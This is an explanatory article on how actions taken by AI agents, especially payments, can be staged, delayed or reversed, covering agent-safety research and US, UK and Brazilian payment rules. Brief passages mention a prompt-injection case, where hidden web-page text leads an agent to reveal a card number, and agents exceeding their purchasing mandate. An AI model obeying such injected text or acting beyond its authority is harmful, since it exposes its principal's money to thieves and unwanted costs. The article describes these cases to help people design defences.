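# Which real-world actions can be staged, delayed or undone, and what that means for AI agents

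## What does it mean to stage, delay or undo an action?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, calling web services, filling in forms or sending messages. Each request to a tool is a tool call. Agents now pay invoices, delete files, write to customers and accept contract terms for a principal, the person or organisation whose authority they use. Some of these actions are mistakes, and the harm they do depends a good deal on whether somebody can stop the action before it takes effect or undo it afterwards.

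People had ways to stage, delay and undo actions long before there were AI agents. Databases discard half-finished changes, shops accept returns, and some email programs wait a few seconds before sending. These methods differ in how long they are available, who may use them and how often they succeed, and some actions have none. They matter for consequential actions, which change something outside the agent's own workspace (so not its scratch notes) and which the principal would pay to reverse if they were wrong.

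### One payment too many

Suppose a company's agent orders a payment of £4,800 to a supplier. The bank makes the payment but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent orders the payment again, and the supplier receives £9,600 in total. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in agents that restart computing jobs and delete stored files, where a response can time out after the change has gone through and the retry creates a duplicate.

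The second payment passes through five moments. At 10:04 the agent has prepared it by filling in the payee, account and amount, but no money has moved. A few seconds later the agent releases the order to the bank. By 10:05 the payment is effective, meaning the extra £4,800 is in the supplier's account. On Thursday a bookkeeper compares the bank statement with the invoices and notices the mistake. The following Wednesday the supplier sends the money back, which is a reversal only in a loose sense.

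Staging and delay work before an action takes effect, while restoration and compensation work only afterward. Staging means preparing an action in full but keeping it from taking effect until a person or an automatic check releases it. Here, the order would enter a queue at 10:04 and wait there until the bookkeeper approved it. A delay, or hold, is a fixed time between the order and its effect during which someone can cancel, as when a bank accepts an order on Monday and moves the money on Tuesday. Exact restoration returns things to their earlier state before anyone outside has seen or relied on the change. Compensation is a further action, such as the supplier's refund, that offsets the first at a known cost without erasing it.

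### Before the effect

Staging and delaying a payment both hold the money for a while, but a staged payment goes out only if someone approves it, while a delayed payment goes out at the scheduled time even if nobody reviews it. *Right to History* (2026) describes a design for software that checks and records what agents do. A person can approve or reject a waiting action, and the software rejects it if nobody answers within a set time. This default is cautious, but it can still do harm, because staff go unpaid if nobody reviews their wage payment.

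After a person approves an action in that design, the software runs its checks again, because the agent's permissions may have changed while the action waited. Zheng and colleagues point out that what an agent saw when it planned may also no longer be true when the action takes effect. If the bookkeeper had approved the second £4,800 payment using a list of unpaid invoices that predated the first, staging would have achieved nothing.

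An action that nobody can undo can often still be staged, and staging is especially useful for such actions. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) separates ordinary database changes, which a system must be able to undo, from "real actions", such as a cash dispenser paying out or the movement of an aeroplane's wing. Real actions "may be deferred but not undone". The system therefore records the intended action, continues with the rest of the work, and performs the action only at commit, when a database makes a group of changes permanent and visible to others. If the work fails before then, the system discards the record and no cash comes out. Each deferred action also carries an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that the system can discard duplicates. If the agent had reused the first order's number and the bank had checked it, the supplier would have received only one payment, with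 nothing to undo.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The system lets an agent change files in a private copy of the workspace and holds every outward-facing action, such as a message or a web request, in an "effect outbox". A check then examines the whole task: what the agent read, what it derived from that, where the result is going and whether the agent has the authority to send it. If the task passes, the system applies the file changes to the real workspace and releases the held actions. If it fails, the system discards the changes and cancels any actions still waiting. The check covers the whole task because each step can look harmless on its own. In one example, an agent reads server logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and drafts a note to colleagues, and the leak can be detected only by tracing the key from the logs to the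 note.

Chen and colleagues tested their system on 45 tasks, each with a risky effect built in. An unprotected agent carried out the effect every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the effects and detected another five too late to prevent them, while the new system stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk their system tracks, so the result is better evidence that it handles those risks than that it would catch an unfamiliar mistake.

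Some actions cannot be held in an outbox. Gray's example was a travel agency that arranges flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but for the airline the booking is complete as soon as it is made. After that, the agency cannot erase the booking and can only cancel it, which is a further transaction. An action also cannot be held back when a later step needs its real result, such as a confirmed seat or the answer to an email.

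### After the effect

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand must hold the earlier state in full.
2. The principal must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change.

The duplicate payment meets the requirement about records, since the bank's ledger shows what each balance was. It fails the other two because the company cannot take money out of the supplier's account, and the supplier has received the money and may have spent it. A mistaken edit to a private spreadsheet, with yesterday's version saved, meets all three.

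The requirement about outsiders excludes many actions. Deleting a public message or restoring a backup doesn't make readers forget what the message said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. If a change merely triggers a notification, they classify it by whether the change itself is recoverable. They concede that the boundary between these two cases needs clearer guidance.

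Restoring an earlier version can also erase later work. If an agent spoils a document at noon and a colleague adds a page at one o'clock, restoring the morning's copy removes the new page along with the damage. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this kind of loss in tests on files and databases. Gray anticipated the problem in systems where many users change the same record, and one of his solutions was to log the difference instead of the old and new values. If the company's bank balance was £50,000 before the second payment, and rent and wages have gone out since, resetting it to £50,000 would wipe out the rent and wages too, whereas adding £4,800 corrects only the mistake. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, which is not true of two people's edits to one sentence.

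Adding the money back is compensation, which accountants have long preferred to erasure. As Gray noted, a good accountant annotates an error and makes a new entry to offset it, rather than altering the books. The mistaken payment stays on record with a refund beside it, and something usually remains unrepaired, in this case nine days without the money and about an hour of the bookkeeper's time. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to let people roll back an agent's work across ordinary applications. They caution that compensating steps counteract an effect without guaranteeing a full rollback: "a checkpoint is not time travel". Waghmare and Sufi insist that the existence of a refund button doesn't prove that little is left unrepaired.

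### Five classes, and where they blur

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes, meant for software that decides whether an agent may make a tool call without asking.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Reading a bank balance |
| R1, restorable | The principal writes back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private document that has a saved earlier version |
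| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a shared system |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes it good | Emailing a confidential file to a customer |

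A class describes a call that succeeds as requested. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. Calls that the software does not recognise count as R4. The class depends on the action and its setting, not on the tool's name. For example, the private edit is R1 only if a copy of the earlier version exists. Under these definitions, the duplicate payment would be R2 if the supplier had a standing agreement to return overpayments at no charge, and R3 if the company had to ask for the money back with no guarantee of getting it.

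In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) instead use four classes: no change, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They define an action as reversible if a second action can return the world exactly to its earlier state. They count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas under Waghmare and Sufi's disclosure rule an email to an outsider would be R4. Each classification is reasonable for some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not the disclosure of a salary list to the wrong person.

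The schemes also disagree about payments. Zhai and colleagues call a settled payment irreversible, and so do Yang and colleagues. That is right when the sender acts alone, but too pessimistic when the supplier is willing to return the money.

Written definitions do not remove the need for judgement. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for several hundred tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label and 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo. One co-author's assisted review cannot measure how often independent people would agree, but it suggests that ratings depend heavily on assumptions about who might be watching and who would be available to help. The classes also do not measure severity. A misspelled birthday greeting is R4 but trivial, while a compensable action can do serious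 harm before the compensation arrives.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable agent would not make these problems less pressing, because no planner, however good, can unsend a delivered email. They argue that the problems shrink only if people change the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last. Their argument concerns users who change their minds halfway through a task, and it is hard to dispute in that case. It is weaker for plain errors, because a better agent would check whether the first payment had gone through before ordering a second.

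### Noticing in time

A reversal window is the time after an action takes effect during which some party may still reverse it. Let *W* be its length, *D* the time until somebody notices the mistake, and *A* the time that person needs to act. The window helps only if *D* + *A* < *W*. In the example, *D* is three days, so a window of 24 or even 48 hours is too short. If an automatic search for repeated invoice numbers had run on Monday evening, 24 hours would have been enough. The same inequality applies to a delay, except that *W* and *D* are measured from when the action is ordered.

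A mistaken payment can take much longer than three days to find. Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) reports on an exercise that compares public bodies' records every two years to find fraud and error. The latest round found £1.1 million in duplicate payments to creditors. If a body's own checks miss a duplicate made just after one round, it could go unnoticed for most of the two years until the next. The money may still be recoverable then. The participating bodies estimated that about 96 per cent of the round's £6.0 million in overpayments and additional income, which includes more than duplicate payments, was available for recovery or collection. But a claim made that late depends on whoever has the money still being around and able to pay, rather than on a short reversal window.

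Watching an agent work does not guarantee that a person will notice errors early, either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Participants were often highly confident even as they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. The study covered programming rather than bookkeeping, but a duplicate payment is a similar hidden defect because each payment order looks correct on its own.

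Meanwhile, the agent keeps working, perhaps relying on a bank balance that is £4,800 too low. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures drawn from incidents, describes errors that spread into later steps like this, and cases in which users regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. Because an agent works through a sequence of operations, there could have been a window to step in, but in these incidents it "closed before anyone could use it". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists things to measure in long agent runs, including the delay before detection and the outside effects that remain after a restoration.

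### Five questions to ask of any action

How far a principal can rely on taking an action back depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can the principal hold the action first, by staging it or by a delay? The company could have staged its payment whatever the bank's rules on refunds.
2. How long is the reversal window, and when does it start? A window that runs from the order may be half gone before the effect is visible to anyone.
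3. Who may use it? The power may lie with the sender, the recipient, a company in between or a court, and an agent's principal is often not the one who holds it.
4. On what grounds? Some rules let a person withdraw for any reason, while others require fraud or a particular kind of error, and "my agent did it" may be neither.
5. How often does it work? A right to ask for the money back is worth little if most recipients refuse or have already spent it.

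## Can a bank transfer be called back?

When a company tells its bank to pay a supplier, the bank sends its own order to the next bank, and so on until the last bank credits the supplier's account. The payment reaches finality when the system's rules no longer let the sender reverse it alone. In the United States, this can happen within seconds, when a bank acts on the order, or several days after the money arrives, depending on which system carries the payment. An agent that picks the fastest system usually has the least time to reverse the payment.

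### Batch payments

The American system in which payments are easiest to reverse is the automated clearing house, or ACH, through which banks exchange payments in batches. Employers use it for wages and companies use it for bills. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) traces it to the 1970s, when the Federal Reserve and the banking industry wanted to reduce the use of paper cheques. An ordinary ACH payment takes one to three business days, and a same-day version costs more.

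A company that makes a mistake in an ACH payment can reverse it with a second entry, without the payee's consent. Nacha, which writes the ACH network's rules, sets out the conditions in *Reversals and Enforcement*. The reversal must reach the payee's bank within five banking days after the original payment settled, and its amount must match the original exactly. Nacha permits reversals for a duplicate, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, certain date errors, and certain wage payments to people leaving their jobs. *Reversals* (2021), Nacha's one-page briefing for companies, classes every other reason as improper, including a company's discovery that it could not afford the payment.

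Reversals take money out of other people's accounts, so Nacha polices them. The payee's bank can return an improper reversal within two banking days, or within about 60 days if the payee is a consumer who complains. Wilful or reckless misuse becomes an "egregious violation" once it involves 500 entries, or several entries that together reach $500,000. The most serious class of violation carries a fine of up to $500,000 per occurrence. An agent that used reversals to undo any kind of payment could pass 500 entries by reversing one large payroll file.

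Even a proper reversal can fail, because it debits the payee's account and the payee's bank can return the debit unpaid if the money has gone.

### Wires

A wire is a transfer, often of a large sum, that banks process individually. Section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have enacted, governs attempts to call one back. The New York State Senate publishes New York's version as *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*.

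Until the bank accepts the order, the sender can cancel it for any reason, by phone, in writing or electronically, as long as the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act. If the sender and the bank use a security procedure, such as a code, the cancellation must pass it too unless the bank agrees otherwise. If a company's AI agent holds the only credentials, a bookkeeper who spots an error may lose time persuading the bank that she speaks for the company.

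Under section 4A-209, the company's bank accepts an order by executing it, which means sending its own order to the next bank. An automated system can do that almost at once. After that, the company can cancel only if its bank agrees or a rule of the transfer system allows it, and the bank must also cancel its order to the next bank.

Once the payee's bank has accepted a payment, cancelling it requires more than the bank's agreement. The payment must also have been unauthorised, or the sender must have made one of three mistakes: paying twice, paying someone who was not entitled to the money, or paying more than the payee was entitled to. A payment system's rules cannot extend this list. The duplicate £4,800 payment would qualify for cancellation if it were an American wire, but the supplier's bank could still refuse.

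Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a sender whose bank consents to an attempt to cancel after acceptance must cover that bank's losses and expenses, including reasonable lawyers' fees, even if the attempt fails. The payee's bank may take the money back from the payee only as far as the law on mistake and restitution allows.

Courts can take years to decide whether a mistaken transfer must be returned. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon and instead sent them about $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Some lenders returned their share. Others kept roughly $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed them the money anyway. A federal court sided with them in 2021, and an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022.

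### Instant payments

Two American systems settle payments within seconds at any hour. The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, opened RTP in 2017, and the Federal Reserve opened FedNow in 2023. By September 2025 each carried payments of up to $10 million. Benton lists both as irrevocable. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024), customers have full access to the money immediately.

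After that, the sender can only ask for the money back. FedNow has separate messages for requesting and making a return. The return is a new payment in the opposite direction, so it counts as compensation. Article 4A of the code, which includes section 4A-211, also governs FedNow payments except where it conflicts with federal consumer law. A payee's bank that has accepted a payment can therefore refuse to send it back. On RTP, too, the sender's bank can request a return but cannot compel one.

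Benton explains that a consumer's own bank may owe a refund for an unauthorised instant payment even when it cannot recover the money. The bank then bears the loss, and the transfer is not reversed.

### A payroll file sent twice

Suppose an American company pays 40 employees $2,500 each. On Thursday afternoon its agent uploads the payroll file, receives no confirmation and uploads the file again. The company has now ordered $200,000 in wages instead of $100,000. A payroll clerk notices the mistake on Monday morning.

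If the payments went through ACH and settled on Friday, Monday is the first banking day after settlement, and the clerk has until the end of the week to get reversals to the employees' banks. Duplicate payments are a permitted reason for reversal. The company sends 40 reversing entries of $2,500 each. If 35 employees still have the money, the company recovers $87,500 within a few days.

The other five reversals may fail. A reversal must match the original amount, so the company cannot take back only the $1,900 an employee has left. That employee's bank either returns the whole debit or lets the account go overdrawn. The company must then arrange repayment of up to $12,500 with people who may have spent it in good faith. If the clerk had noticed two weeks later, all 40 reversals would have been too late, and the employees' banks could have returned them as improper.

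If the agent instead used an instant system, all 80 payments would be final by Thursday evening. On Monday the company's bank could send 40 return requests. Section 4A-211 allows cancellation for duplicates, so the employees' banks may agree, but each can refuse. A bank may well want its customer's consent before it takes wages out of an account.

Most of the money would probably come back under either payment system, because the employees know the company, expect to be paid again next month and can often agree to a deduction from their next wages. If the money had gone to forty strangers, they would have less reason to cooperate, and the difference between the two systems would matter much more.

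### Cryptocurrency transfers

Bitcoin and similar currencies have no bank that could agree to cancel a transfer. The sender signs a transfer with a secret key, and a network of computers adds it to a shared ledger as part of a batch called a block. Before that happens, the sender may be able to replace the transfer with a different one by offering a higher fee. Afterwards, reversing it would mean rewriting the ledger, and each new block makes that harder. If an agent pays the wrong address, the company may not know whom to ask for the money back, because the ledger does not link addresses to names.

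Some companies can nevertheless stop the money from moving. Tether and Circle, which issue tokens that track the dollar, can freeze tokens held at a particular address. An exchange, where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency, can freeze the account of a customer who receives stolen funds. These companies generally act on evidence of crime or a legal order, and a freeze alone does not repay anyone.

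Reversing transfers on the ledger is much rarer. In 2016 developers and users of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, changed its ledger to undo a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Some users rejected the change and kept the old ledger running, so the currency split in two. A company that has paid the wrong address cannot expect developers and users to change the ledger to recover its money.

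### How often does recall work?

The best American figures on recalling transfers come from fraud cases. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has a team that tries to freeze stolen money before thieves can move it on. If a victim's complaint meets the team's criteria, the team asks a contact at the receiving bank to freeze the money. It can also pursue money that has moved to other accounts if it learns where the money went.

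The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* covers 3,900 of these cases, in which banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* covers 3,574 cases involving transfers within the United States, in which banks froze $507 million of $833 million, or 61 per cent. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves 326 international cases, in which banks froze about $172 million of $331 million, or 52 per cent.

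The FBI labels the domestic percentage a "recovery rate", but it measures money frozen, which may still be far from being returned to its owner. In spring 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and other victims wired money there too. The freeze after the first complaint prompted the receiving bank to query the Oregon payment, and the sending bank then recalled it. Prosecutors in Oregon also filed a forfeiture action to recover stolen funds. When several victims have paid into one account, somebody has to decide how much each of them gets.

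The 58 per cent probably also overstates what a company could achieve alone. The cases averaged almost $300,000 each, and the FBI intervened in them. In August 2025 a group of home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their lawyers. They reported the fraud to their bank, and their real lawyers tried but could not reach the receiving bank. The FBI team contacted that bank and learned that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

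The $679 million is about 3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the centre in 2025. That share understates how well bank transfers can be called back, because more than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, which banks often cannot freeze, and the $679 million excludes money that banks recovered without the FBI's help.

Brazil's figure, which counts money actually returned, is much lower. Its central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that carried almost 80 billion payments in 2025. Since 2021, Pix has had a special return mechanism, known by its Portuguese initials, MED, for fraud and for operational failures by banks. The Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, an October 2025 presentation, gives the average recovery for the year as 9.3 per cent of the contested value.

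The central bank explains that the mechanism could block and return only money still in the first account that received it. Fraudsters quickly spread the money across other accounts, often ones whose owners lend or sell access to them, so the first account was often empty by the time the victim complained.

The American and Brazilian percentages are not directly comparable. The American figure counts money frozen in large cases that the FBI selected, while the Brazilian figure counts money returned as a share of everything that customers contested. Neither is a good estimate for a duplicate payment to a known supplier, because both describe fraud, where recipients were trying to get away with the money. An honest supplier has no reason to empty its account. The Scottish public bodies that considered most of their overpayments recoverable were dealing largely with recipients they could identify.

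### Following the money in Brazil

Version 2.0 of the Brazilian mechanism traces money beyond the first account. When a victim complains, their bank opens a recovery case in a central directory. The directory's software maps the later transfers, picks the routes the stolen money most likely took, and notifies the banks along them. Those banks must immediately block the suspicious funds.

The Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, a guide for participating banks, sets the timetable:

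- The customer has 80 days from the payment to contest it.
- The bank must open the case within 30 minutes of the complaint in 95 per cent of cases, before it examines whether the complaint is justified.
- The receiving banks then have up to seven days to decide whether their customers took part in a fraud.
- If they confirm it, the victim's bank has 72 hours to begin the return.

Banks freeze the money before they investigate, because thieves can move it in seconds. If new money arrives in a blocked account during the investigation, the bank must block that too, up to the amount requested.

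The central bank's presentation includes a hypothetical example in which a victim loses 1,000 reais. The first request recovers nothing because the account is empty. The second recovers 200 reais, the third nothing and the fourth 50. The last account contains 800 reais, and the system takes the 750 still missing. Under the old rules, the victim would have received nothing. In real cases, though, fraudsters may have withdrawn the money as cash or spent it.

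The system returns money only along an unbroken chain of confirmed fraud, so a shop that unknowingly sold a phone to the fraudster keeps its payment. If a bank in the middle of the chain decides that its customer was innocent, the system also can't recover money from accounts it could reach only through that customer.

Banks have had to use version 2.0 since 2 February 2026, but at first it still covered only the original transaction. The Banco Central do Brasil's *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026) scheduled the deeper tracing for 11 May. Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) reports that the central bank confirmed in August that the tracing had been running since that date. In March officials were still drawing up indicators of how well the new version works. The 9.3 per cent therefore describes the old mechanism, and it is still unclear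 how much the tracing has improved on it.

Dishonest senders can also abuse a stronger right to recall payments. A fraudster can pay a merchant, say that the payment was a mistake and ask for the money back, then report the original payment as fraud and receive a second refund. Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026) reports that merchants now have 80 days instead of 30 to contest a fraudulent return, a change meant to protect them from losing money twice through such refunds. When payments are final, a merchant can hand over the goods without worrying that the buyer will take the money back.

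### Which mistakes qualify?

Whether a transfer can be recalled depends as much on the reason as on the timing. The table compares six mistakes under the ACH rules, section 4A-211 and the Brazilian return mechanism. A "yes" means only that the sender or its bank may use the procedure, which can still fail if the recipient's account is empty.

| What went wrong | ACH reversal, within five banking days | Wire already accepted by the payee's bank | Forced return on Pix |
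|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the same payment twice | Yes | If the bank agrees | No |
| The bank sends a single order twice | Yes | If the bank agrees | Yes |
| The agent chooses the wrong payee | Yes | If the bank agrees | No |
| The agent enters too large an amount | Yes | If the bank agrees | No |
| A fraudster deceives the sender | Not a listed reason | Arguably, if the bank agrees | Yes, for 80 days |
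| The agent buys something the company did not need, at the agreed price | No | No | No |

The first two rows differ on Pix because the Brazilian rules distinguish a bank's failure from a customer's mistake. A bank that transmits one order twice can request the return of the second payment, but it cannot do so when the customer gives two orders and wanted only one. An agent that retries after a missing confirmation gives two valid orders, so the bank cannot request the return of the duplicate, even if the missing confirmation was the bank's fault.

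The payee can still choose to send the money back. On Pix, anyone who receives a payment can return all or part of it within 90 days, for any reason. To avoid paying the wrong person, the central bank mainly advises checking the recipient's name before confirming. An agent could do this too, but only if someone has told it which name to expect.

The last row is the hardest for companies that use agents. Suppose an agent has permission to buy office equipment and orders 60 desks for a company with 20 employees. It pays the right supplier the right amount, once. The supplier is entitled to keep the money unless the purchase contract or consumer law provides otherwise. The Banco Central do Brasil leaves commercial disagreements like this to the courts.

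Calling the payment unauthorised would probably not get it recalled, because the company gave the agent access to the account and the order passed the bank's security checks. For ordinary business transfers, a bank will usually treat such an order as the company's own, even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or used poor judgement. Different rules apply to card purchases and some consumer payments.

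### Holding the money

Since October 2024, UK banks have also been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Normally the money must arrive by the end of the next business day. The delay gives the bank time to contact the customer, who may still believe the fraudster, before the money leaves the account.

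In Brazil, a receiving bank that suspects fraud can block the money for up to 72 hours, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2025). The bank must use that time to investigate, then either return the money to the sender or release it to the recipient. Banks have had this power over individuals' accounts since 2021 and over business accounts since September 2025.

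FedNow also lets a receiving bank accept a payment without immediately posting it to the customer's account, for example while it checks the customer against sanctions lists. This briefly delays money that would otherwise be available at once, but the sender cannot use the delay to correct a mistake.

All of these holds depend on a bank's suspicions. A duplicate wage payment to a regular employee or a payment to a known supplier for too many desks may not look suspicious, and the British and Brazilian powers do not cover honest mistakes. A company that wants time to catch such mistakes has to delay its payments itself.

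A company can leave itself time to cancel a payment by giving the bank an order with a later date. Under section 4A-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank cannot accept an American payment order before the date set for carrying it out. Until then, section 4A-211 lets the company cancel for any reason and without anyone's agreement, as long as the bank has time to act. The company can also hold payments in its own queue before sending them to the bank. For cryptocurrency, it can use a wallet that requires two keys, with the agent holding one and an employee the other.

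A delay like this doesn't have to make the payment late. If the payroll agent had submitted its instant payments to the bank on Tuesday, dated for Friday, the clerk could have found the second set on Wednesday and cancelled it. The employees would still have received their wages on Friday.

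## Can a card purchase be reversed, and does it matter that an agent made it?

If the company with 20 employees had bought its 60 desks by card, it would have had more ways to get its money back than after a bank transfer. The supplier could cancel the payment before taking the money or refund it afterwards, and in some disputes the company's bank could reverse the payment without the supplier's consent. These forced reversals mainly cover fraud and failures by the supplier. It is much less clear what happens when an AI agent with permission to use the card buys the wrong thing.

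### Authorisation and capture

A card payment involves a buyer, a merchant and their banks. The buyer's bank is called the issuer because it issued the card. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the banks and sets the rules.

A card purchase starts with authorisation, in which the merchant asks the card issuer to approve a payment of, say, $300. If the issuer agrees, it reserves $300 of the buyer's balance or credit limit, but the merchant has no money yet. The merchant then claims the $300, a step called capture, and the banks move the money over the next few days. Visa's (2024) rulebook has separate rules for authorisation, for the later movement of money and for reversals.

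A café captures its payments the same day. A hotel may authorise a card at check-in and capture the payment at check-out, and many online shops authorise when a customer orders and capture when they ship. If the merchant waits too long to capture the payment, the authorisation lapses, often after about a week for an online purchase and about a month for a hotel.

The gap between reserving the money and capturing it is a form of staging, but the merchant controls when it ends. A buyer usually cannot cancel the reservation alone, so an agent's principal can use the gap only if the merchant cooperates. A shop that waited a day before capturing could offer free cancellation during that day, before any money moved. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* cites a 2025 survey by the payments company Worldpay in which 58 per cent of UK consumers called the ability to cancel within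 24 hours essential if an AI agent was to shop for them. However, sellers of tickets and downloads often deliver and capture at once, which leaves no gap.

### Voids, refunds and chargebacks

A void cancels a payment before the money moves. It comes close to exact restoration, although the buyer may wait a few days for the bank to release the reserved amount. A refund is compensation that the merchant pays after taking the money. In a chargeback, the buyer complains to the bank that issued the card, which takes the money back through the merchant's bank whether or not the merchant agrees.

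| | Void | Refund | Chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The merchant, often at the buyer's request | The merchant, often at the buyer's request | The issuer, after the buyer complains |
| Deadline | Before the merchant captures the payment, or very soon afterwards | Whatever the merchant's policy or the law allows | Often 120 days on Visa |
| Accepted reasons | Any that the merchant accepts | Any that the merchant accepts, or that the law requires | Those on the network's list, such as fraud, non-delivery or a duplicate charge |
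| Who bears the cost | The merchant loses the sale but returns no money | The merchant returns the price and often loses its processing fee | The merchant, usually with an extra fee, unless it contests the chargeback and wins |

SeamlessChex, a payments company, lists Visa's 2026 dispute deadlines as 120 days for fraud and for complaints about goods or services, and 75 to 120 days for authorisation and processing errors. Merchants have 30 days to respond at each stage, but may have less in practice because their payment processor needs the evidence earlier. Stripe, for example, usually gives them 7 to 21 days, according to Chargeflow, which advises merchants on disputes.

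The 120 days can start after the day of purchase. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a notice from the Covid-19 pandemic, counted them from the last date the buyer expected to receive the goods or service if the merchant had gone bankrupt. Under that rule, someone who bought a ticket in January for a July festival could still dispute the charge in October if the organiser had gone bankrupt. Chargeflow mentions an outer limit of 540 days in some cases.

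American law gives credit card holders 60 days to dispute a billing error in writing, counting from when the issuer sent the first statement that showed it. Debit card holders also generally have 60 days from the statement to report an error.

Visa (2026) reports that it processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2019. The 106 million includes disputes that buyers lost, so it doesn't measure how often chargebacks succeed.

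The buyer can lose these rights if the agent doesn't pay by card. Instant bank payments are final, and cryptocurrency payments normally have no chargeback procedure. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a report by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose new payment networks with weaker protection. An agent told to minimise the cost of a $900 laptop might save a few dollars this way and leave the buyer with no chargeback if the laptop never arrives.

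### What counts as unauthorised?

Regulation E, the federal rules for electronic payments from consumers' accounts, limits how much an American consumer can lose when a thief uses a stolen debit card. Consumers who report an unauthorised payment within two days of discovering it are liable for at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if they report later but within 60 days of the bank statement, and losses after those 60 days have no cap. The bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

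The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines "unauthorised" payments narrowly. Someone other than the consumer must have initiated the payment without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments made by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. An official comment adds that if such a person has permission to make payments and exceeds it, the consumer is "fully liable". If a man gives his sister his debit card to buy $50 of groceries and she spends $400 on shoes, his bank owes him nothing under Regulation E.

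Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit doesn't apply if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable for others to believe the user had permission. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his account. He could not claim unauthorised use, even if a different person had made the purchases, because he had benefited from the arrangement.

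The card networks go further than the law and promise cardholders zero liability, but again only for unauthorised purchases. Companies have less protection than consumers because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A company whose agent misuses its debit card must rely on the network's rules and its own contract with its bank.

### Is an AI agent a "person"?

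These definitions predate AI agents. Regulation E refers to a "person" who makes a payment, which it defines as a human being or an organisation. Whether the exclusion covers agents depends partly on how a court would apply "person".

One argument for including them is that a buyer who gives an agent a card number also gives it to the company that operates the agent. A company is a person, so if the agent buys the wrong thing, the company has exceeded its authority just as the sister did. The buyer also chose the agent, wrote its instructions and can withdraw its access, while the bank may see only an order with valid card details.

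The opposing argument is that software is neither a human being nor an organisation, so a buyer who runs an agent on her own laptop may not have given her card to any other person. The official comment's examples are family members and co-workers, whose reliability a buyer can judge much better than she can predict how an agent will read an ambiguous request. The regulation also exists to protect consumers, which is a reason to read its exclusions narrowly.

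But the buyer could still lose if the agent is not a person, because an unauthorised payment must come from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is a tool, like a web browser, the buyer arguably made the purchase herself. To win, she would need to show that the company behind the agent made the payment without authority, and that she had not given the company access to her account. She might manage this if her bank had issued a restricted card number directly to the agent. If she typed her own card number into the agent, the bank seems to have the better argument, whether or not the agent counts as a person.

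The buyer's claim is stronger if hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into revealing her card number and a thief uses it. The thief has no authority to use the card, and under the official comments a payment is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access from the consumer through fraud. The bank could object that the thief deceived the agent and not the consumer, but that argument would be harder to win. Her claim is weaker if the hidden text persuades the agent to order from a dishonest merchant, because the agent she authorised placed the order itself.

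### Who has decided?

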